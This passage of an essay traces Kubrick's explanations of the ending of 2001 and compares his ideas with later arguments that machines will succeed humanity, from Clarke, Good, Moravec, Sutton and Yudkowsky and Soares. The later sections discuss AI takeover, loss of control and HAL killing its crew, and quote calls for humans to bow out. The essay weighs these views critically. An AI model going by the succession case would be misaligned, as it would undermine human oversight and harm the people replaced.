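Kubrick was willing to explain the film's ending "on the lowest level", meaning its plot. He told Gelmis that the object at Jupiter sweeps Bowman into a "star gate", which takes him to another part of the galaxy. There he lives in a "human zoo", a terrestrial environment drawn from his own dreams and imagination. His life passes outside time from middle age to death. He is then reborn as "an enhanced being", which Kubrick said we could also call an angel or a superman, and goes back to Earth ready for the next leap in human evolution.

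Kubrick gave Kohler almost the same account, but added that the zookeepers are godlike entities who have transcended matter and are now "creatures of pure energy". This puts the film's aliens at the end of the sequence he described to Kloman.

A third explanation surfaced in 2018, in a recording of a telephone call with the Japanese television presenter Jun'ichi Yaoi. According to ScreenCrush's *If You Ever Wanted Stanley Kubrick's Explanation of the End of '2001'*, the call comes from raw footage for an unaired documentary on the paranormal. Mental Floss' *Stanley Kubrick Appears to Explain the Ending of 2001* dates the call to 1980 and describes the speaker only as someone "purported to be Kubrick".

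The speaker is probably Kubrick. He gives the same story of energy beings, a zoo and a return as "some kind of superman", although anyone who had read the earlier interviews could have repeated that much. He also says the room is a deliberately inaccurate copy of French architecture, because the aliens had some idea of what Bowman might find pretty but weren't sure. He says people make the same sort of guess about animals in zoos. In 1968 Kubrick had said that the room came from Bowman's mind. The two versions are compatible if the aliens read Bowman's memories badly.

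Kubrick and Clarke settled on these ideas late. In May 1964 Clarke suggested that the aliens might be machines who regarded organic life as "a hideous disease", and Kubrick thought the idea was promising. That October Kubrick proposed robots who build a Victorian environment to put the astronauts at ease, which looks like an early version of the bedroom. On 3 October 1965 he phoned Clarke, worried about the ending, and one of Clarke's ideas seemed right: Bowman would regress to infancy and finish as a baby in orbit. Two days later Clarke found what he considered a logical reason, that the baby was Bowman's image of himself at this stage of his development. Kubrick kept the baby, though he "wasn't too impressed" by the reason.

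Many critics have seen Nietzsche here. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the book that gave Strauss's fanfare its title, man is a rope stretched between the animal and the superman, and the spirit's last transformation is into a child. When Playboy raised the idea that *2001* was "the first Nietzschean film", Kubrick neither accepted nor rejected it, saying he had never intended to convey the film's message in words. He did tell both Kloman and Kohler that the idea of man as the missing link between apes and civilised beings was in the story, and he used the word "superman" himself. The Nietzschean reading fits the shape of the story quite well, but it fits poorly with the cause of Bowman's transformation. Nietzsche's superman has to overcome himself and make his own values after the death of God, whereas Bowman becomes a superman because godlike beings have finished studying him.

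### The ending Kubrick left out

Clarke's novel goes on a little longer than the film. The Star Child reaches Earth, finds nuclear weapons in orbit and sets them off because "he preferred a cleaner sky". Some readers thought he had destroyed the planet. At the end of 1970, Clarke wrote that this had never occurred to him and that he had meant the explosions to be harmless, but that he was no longer so sure. He compared the Star Child to Odysseus, who came home and slaughtered the suitors for wasting his estate, and said that humans had wasted the Earth.

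Kubrick had no such doubts. A forum post under Boing Boing's *Kubrick explains the ending of 2001* quotes his note on the proofs of a piece by Bernstein, presumably the *New Yorker* writer Jeremy Bernstein. "The book does not end with the destruction of the Earth," he wrote, adding that the foetus destroys nuclear weapons, not humanity.

Kubrick doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the film stops earlier. The most likely reason is that he had had enough of bombs after *Dr. Strangelove*, which ends in a series of nuclear explosions. Without the narration, audiences also wouldn't have known what was blowing up. Kloman asked him whether the transformation was an alternative to the end of the world in *Dr. Strangelove*. "Not really," said Kubrick, and he called *2001* a mythological statement about a hero who goes into another world and returns in a godlike form.

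The cut also fits Kubrick's view of the nuclear problem, whether or not he intended it to. Blowing up the bombs would not change the people who built them, and they could build more.

### Placing the characters

The film's characters don't move along Kubrick's sequence in order, which becomes clear if we place each of them on it.

| Character | Position in the sequence | What the film shows | What comes from interviews or the novel |
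|---|---|---|---|
| Man-apes | Biological | They are starving, then learn to kill after the monolith appears | Aliens chose to influence their evolution |
| Humans | Biological, with a great deal of equipment | They hibernate and depend on HAL, but still age and die | Kubrick told Kloman we were almost "a sort of biological machine society already" |
| HAL | All machine | It talks, kills and says it is afraid | Kubrick told Gelmis that such machines would soon share our world |
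| Aliens | Pure energy | Only the monoliths and the bedroom | The energy stage is in Kohler and the novel, the machine stage in the novel |
| Star Child | Unclear | A foetus, apparently of flesh, floating in space | An "enhanced being"; in the novel it can detonate bombs at will |

HAL is an awkward case because it is a machine that was never biological. Kubrick used the phrase "machine entities" for computers like HAL in his interview with Gelmis, and for species that had once been biological in the one with Playboy. He didn't say whether the difference mattered, but it matters to the humans because building HAL doesn't make any of them less mortal.

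Bowman skips the machine stages. He doesn't even benefit from the first step, since he grows old and dies in the bedroom. Human technology carries him as far as Jupiter, and the aliens do everything after that.

In the novel, the aliens who made the monoliths went through a machine stage themselves. They were still flesh and blood when they visited the man-apes. They later moved their brains, and then their thoughts alone, into metal and plastic, and finally gave up matter. All this took no longer than the three million years in which the man-apes' descendants went from bone tools to spaceships. Someone who has only seen the film can't know any of this.

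Beings like this might no longer want tools. While discussing strange forms of life that might exist on the Moon, Kubrick told Playboy that creatures whose intelligence could control matter would not need technology. The monoliths on Earth and the Moon could be left over from a time when the aliens did need it, though that doesn't explain the one at the foot of Bowman's bed.

### Why humans might need the help

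Kubrick suggested to Kloman that the nuclear danger might be an evolutionary problem. He said people were semicivilised, capable of cooperation and affection, but in need of "some sort of transfiguration into a higher form of life". Something close to this happens to Bowman.

Kubrick had doubts about people at least as much as about weapons. Poole quotes Kubrick's reply to an academic who had sent him a study of how Americans reacted to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The lack of concern alarmed Kubrick, who thought most people had either treated the crisis as a bluff or shown "an incredible kind of denial-resignation".

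He sounded more hopeful in Playboy. He argued that every intelligent species must discover nuclear energy at some point, and that any that had lasted a few thousand years afterwards must have found a way to live with the bomb. Meeting one, he thought, would be reassuring and might give us "specific guidelines for our own survival". The reassurance is weaker than he suggested, because meeting a survivor would prove only that survival is possible, and we could not meet the civilisations that had destroyed themselves.

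The aliens in the film transform one man and send him home without offering any guidelines. Poole concludes that alien intervention rescues man "from his primitive self". That is a fair account of the plan, but the film ends before the Star Child rescues anyone. In the 1980 recording, Kubrick says we can only guess what happens when the Star Child gets back.

Kubrick did not expect much from ordinary evolution either. When Kohler asked him about drugs, he said the brain filters out experience that has no survival value in order to produce "man the worker". As computers take over the work, he thought, the brain's evolutionary development "will no longer be particularly relevant", and people will have time for drugs that enhance perception. He said he had not taken LSD himself. His theory of the brain closely resembles the one in Aldous Huxley's *The Doors of Perception* (1954), which describes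 the brain as a "reducing valve" that lets through only what we need to stay alive.

This is poor biology. The human brain took shape long before anyone had a job, and natural selection continues as long as some people have more children than others, whether or not they work. Kubrick never connected this remark with the one about the weapon-tool, but together they have an interesting consequence. If using tools built the brain, and automated tools remove the pressure on it to develop, then the process that began with Moonwatcher's bone stops at about the time people build HAL. By then, people would have nuclear weapons and, on Kubrick's account, the instincts of four million years ago.

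## How does Kubrick's idea compare with later accounts of machines as our successors?

Kubrick's remarks imply that the evolution of the human brain stops mattering once computers take over the work. Clarke had already argued that thinking machines would go on to replace the people who build them. He made this argument in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future*, his book about the limits of technology, which he published in 1962, two years before he began working with Kubrick.

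### Clarke's last tool

In *Quotes*, Arsov (2025) reprints long extracts from the 1999 edition and notes where that edition differs from the first. The changes he lists in this chapter mostly update its examples.

Clarke starts with a primate who finds that his forelimbs can hold sticks and stones. He then quotes Sherwood Washburn and follows his account of how tools shaped the human body. In Clarke's version, the first tool users "doomed themselves" by starting a process that ended in their own extinction. Clarke concludes that it would be more accurate to say "tools invented man" than the reverse. He says the cycle is about to begin again, but with a difference: the ape-men's tools caused them to evolve into their successor, whereas "the tool we have invented *is* our successor".

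Clarke had therefore published Washburn's milder theory before he read *African Genesis*. Clarke's primate uses sticks and stones to kill game and to fight, but also to dig up roots and do "a hundred other jobs". Kubrick could have learned from Clarke that tool use drove the evolution of the brain, but not that the tools had to be weapons.

The claim that a tool will succeed us needs a separate argument, because a tool can change its users without outthinking them. Clarke's case is mainly about materials. Nerve cells are slow and bulky, and the mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that electronic ones could be ten billion times more efficient. A living body also uses most of its energy to rebuild itself. Machines can withstand the cold of space and last through the centuries of travel between stars, so Clarke expected humans to explore space and machines to conquer it. People might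 merge with machines for a time, but he thought the organic part would eventually become a hindrance. Intelligence can arise only from life, he wrote, but "it may then discard it", and perhaps later discard matter too. Kubrick described much the same sequence to Kloman six years later.

Clarke saw "nothing to regret" in this, reasoning that no individual lives for ever, so a species shouldn't expect to either. He also dismissed hostile machines as absurd because he thought greater intelligence brings greater cooperativeness. He gave no real evidence for that, and he later helped invent HAL, a computer that kills members of its crew.

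His parallel with the ape-men is also less reassuring than he makes it sound. The ape-men disappeared because their descendants gradually became us, with each generation only slightly different from its parents. If machines replaced us, the last humans would have descendants only in a figurative sense.

In *Tomorrow's Explorers*, an introduction to a book of photographs taken by space probes, Clarke (2003) connected the argument of his 1962 chapter to the film. He recalled Kubrick's cut from the bone to the satellite and imagined how the story might one day read: "tools invented man, who invented new tools, which replaced him". This summarizes the chapter well but *2001* poorly, because in the film Bowman switches off the new tool, HAL, and the being that comes after humanity is a transformed man.

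### Good's intelligence explosion

Clarke's machines win because they are made of better materials. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers during the Second World War, gave a different reason in a short argument in his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be the last invention people ever need to make.

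By Good's definition, the machine surpasses every human designer, so it can improve on human designs. But the improvements need not continue at the same pace. Suppose the first machine adds ten points to some measure of ability, and each later generation adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never reaches twenty points. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Good didn't show which case applies, so "unquestionably" was too strong, although even the first case could leave people well behind.

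Good's final sentence includes a condition that people often leave out: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops quoting just before this condition, while flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the full passage. Good thought it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made this point about control. He had made it himself in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people.

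Good nevertheless opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

Good certainly advised Kubrick, but the accounts give few details. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, says only that Kubrick called on him while making the film. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood for this in 1967, whereas the Virginia Tech library says he did the work while teaching at Oxford, before he moved to the United States that year. The library's version is more likely. Kubrick was making the film in England, and he told Kohler that a year and a half of effects work followed the shooting with the actors, which puts most of HAL's scenes in 1966 or earlier. The library adds that HAL "presumably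 owed much to the mind of Jack Good", but this is a guess, since none of these accounts records what Good told Kubrick.

Kubrick used Good's term when he told Kohler that the only real question about the film's predictions had been "the concept of the ultra-intelligent machine". He could have picked it up from Good, the paper or Clarke. HAL fits only part of the concept. It stops being docile, which is the danger implied by Good's condition, but it never designs a better computer, and its twin on Earth is an identical model. In interviews, Kubrick spoke about computers that learn from experience, but not about ones that redesign themselves.

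Clarke took up that idea only after the film came out. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, December 1968), he discussed Good by name and predicted "a kind of chain reaction" in which each generation of computers might last only a few months. He imagined perhaps a million people living on a mostly wild Earth while a culture of ultraintelligent machines developed separately in the sea or in orbit. He thought this arrangement could last for centuries and that the machines might eventually leave for the stars. He closed by suggesting that our role might be not to worship God "but to create him". Kubrick's godlike beings, by contrast, evolved on other planets, and humans had no part in creating them.

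### *Mind Children* and *A.I.*

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned these ideas into a full theory of inheritance. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that people pass on both genes and culture, and that culture was becoming the more important. Once robots could maintain and improve themselves without us, culture could continue without human bodies. The human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and Moravec thought we should be as pleased about this as parents are when their children outdo them.

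Moravec also described a way for individuals to join the machines. A robot surgeon would examine a living brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a computer simulation until the whole mind was running in a machine. This would preserve the person only if a person is a pattern rather than particular tissue, which he believed and many philosophers dispute. People who copied their minds might survive if he was right, but everyone else would live on only through the machines that descended from humanity.

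Kubrick read *Mind Children* and used it in his work on a film of "Super-Toys Last All Summer Long", a 1969 story by the British writer Brian Aldiss about a synthetic boy who wonders whether he is real. He had been trying to film the story since the early 1980s. The science-fiction novelist Ian Watson recalls in his memoir *Plumbing Stanley Kubrick* that Kubrick gave him *Pinocchio* and a copy of *Mind Children* at their first meeting in early 1990. Watson wrote scenes for Kubrick from May 1990 until January 1991.

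Moravec did not learn of this until later. In *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book*, Moravec (2001) recalls that Kubrick's assistant Anthony Frewin left him a phone message in mid-1993, saying that Kubrick had greatly appreciated *Mind Children* and wanted to read its sequel. Frewin wouldn't say what the project was. Moravec sent the chapters as he finished them, the last on 17 May 1994. Frewin told him that Kubrick had wanted to speak to him but was very busy, and then the contact ended. The sequel came out as *Robot* a few months before Kubrick died in March 1999.

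None of this can have influenced *2001*, which came out twenty years before *Mind Children*. Moravec thinks Kubrick liked the book because it set out ideas Kubrick had settled on decades before, and he quotes the Kloman interview in support. That is quite plausible, but Moravec never got to ask Kubrick.

The book's effect on the later film is easier to trace, although it wasn't there from the start. Watson says the robots' dialogue had to be simple and literal-minded, with no "fast-track cybernetic intellects out-thinking the human race". Steven Spielberg made the finished film, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), from Kubrick's material, and such minds appear only in its last part. Two thousand years later, after humanity has died out, advanced robots dig the boy, David, out of the ice and bring back the woman he regards as his mother. Moravec recognised the idea of robots resurrecting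 a human as one from his book. Some reviewers blamed the ending on Spielberg, but Watson has said it is close to what he wrote for Kubrick.

Kubrick did eventually plan a story in which machines inherit the Earth rather than seize it. Watson mentions global warming, a flooded New York and an ice age in the storyline he took over. People leave behind robots, which are fascinated by their makers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil approved of this and, in *Spielberg catches Kubrick's baton* (2001), predicted that future AIs would likewise "revere their biological ancestors" because they would know where they came from. But AIs could know this without revering us, just as people may know they descend from creatures like Clarke's ape-men without revering them.

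Aldiss attributed a more direct view to Kubrick, saying in 1997 that Kubrick thought androids might eventually take over and be an improvement on the human race. The remark is second-hand, and Aldiss was not neutral, since Kubrick had fired him, but it agrees with what Kubrick told Kloman about the perfection of the non-biological condition. Even in this account Kubrick was not certain, and he doesn't seem to have said anything so blunt in public.

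### Should we welcome a successor?

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, predicted that machines would succeed us, but as a warning rather than a recommendation. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) wrote that our reign would end "before long" and compared humanity to a company heading for bankruptcy.

In "Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI" (2003), Steven Dick, an astronomer who became NASA's chief historian, asked what very old civilisations would be like, without entering the argument about value. His answer rests on his "intelligence principle", which holds that a society that can improve its intelligence will do so, because those that don't will lose out. Since culture changes much faster than genes, he expected most civilisations that survive for thousands or millions of years to have replaced biological minds with artificial ones.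 Kubrick reasoned about age in a similar way in his Playboy interview. Dick's version is more careful because he says what drives the change, but we still have no example of a civilisation that has been through it.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, applies the idea to Earth. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he quoted a passage from *Robot*, the book whose draft chapters Moravec had sent to Kubrick. In it, Moravec advises people "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". Sutton argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that succession to digital minds or augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity and can decide what happens, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the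 most intelligent things tend to gain resources and power in the long run. He said that we can choose whether to see our successors as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

If Sutton's premises are true, machines will probably end up in charge. It doesn't follow that this would be good, since the most powerful party is often not the most deserving. Whether his first premise stays true is also partly up to us. Governments have no common policy on such machines, but they have agreed to limit other dangerous technologies, including the nuclear weapons in orbit that Kubrick nearly put in his film.

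The American entrepreneur and writer Daniel Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, and not humanity, decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco. He doesn't want companies to race ahead, because an unconscious optimiser that replaced us wouldn't meet his standard. But nobody has a reliable way to check whether a machine meets it. Bowman lived and worked with HAL and still couldn't say whether it had feelings.

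Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI wouldn't be a worthy successor to humanity. Companies train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and training can produce goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep us alive and would probably fill the future with things no human would value. Yudkowsky and Soares think a universe of joyful artificial minds might be good, but they see no reason to expect present methods to produce one. The book's certainty is hard to justify, but even a modest chance of human extinction would be a strong reason to stop.

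Other critics object to being replaced even by a worthy successor. People alive now have plans and children, and few have agreed to be replaced. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The requirement for public support means that even someone sure the machines would be wonderful could have a reason to sign.

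In the same month, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asked why the case for succession attracts people. He suggested that it spreads partly because it relieves a painful conflict by letting people who build dangerous technology, or feel powerless to stop it, see the result as progress. This doesn't show that the case is wrong, but it is a reason for caution about Kubrick's view too, because he feared death intensely and believed in a process that would abolish it.

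### Four points of comparison

| Account | Who makes the successor? | By what process? | What of us continues? | Is that good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | Aliens | They transform one man | Bowman, in some form | Left open |
| Kubrick's interviews | Each advanced species, for itself | Science ends ageing, then machinery replaces the body | The mind | Yes |
| Clarke, 1962 | Humans | Technological evolution overtakes biology | Intelligence, but not the species | Nothing to regret |
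| Good, 1965 | Humans, then machines | Machines design better machines | Perhaps our image | Only if the machine is docile |
| Moravec | Humans, then robots | Robots improve themselves and outcompete us | Culture, and any copied minds | Yes |
| Dick | Any long-lived civilisation | Competition favours greater intelligence | Knowledge and intelligence | No verdict |
| Sutton | AI researchers | The most intelligent gain power | What our "offspring" learn from us | Probably |
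| Faggella | Humans, after careful preparation | A deliberate handover | Consciousness and the growth of value | Only if it is worthy |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI companies | Training produces goals nobody chose | Probably nothing | A catastrophe |

Kubrick's film differs most from the others on who makes the successor. In every later account about Earth, people could act differently, and much of the argument is about whether they should. In *2001* the aliens decide without asking Bowman or anyone else, and no one in the film can approve or refuse. Engineers can therefore learn little from it about what they ought to build, beyond the warning in HAL.

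Kubrick's interviews are closer to Moravec than to Good, but Kubrick describes a cure for death that gets out of control. Good's process can happen without changing anyone's body and could be over within years, whereas Kubrick was thinking of at least centuries and sometimes millions of years. Change that slow would give people time to notice that something had gone wrong.

Kubrick praised the non-biological condition as a benefit to the creatures who attain it. They live longer and know more, assuming that they are still the same creatures. If HAL's descendants replaced us, they would have these benefits and we would be dead. Moravec moves rather easily between humans becoming machines and machines replacing humans, and calling machines our children, as Kubrick also did, makes that easier.

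When he made *2001*, Kubrick thought that minds would be better off without biology and that machines might deserve as much respect as people. He could hold both views without wanting AI to replace humanity, so they don't make him an early supporter of that idea. Aldiss's report and the plans for *A.I.* suggest that he later came closer to supporting it, or at least found it a good subject for a film. In *A.I.*, though, the machines that outlive humanity can bring David's mother back for only one day.
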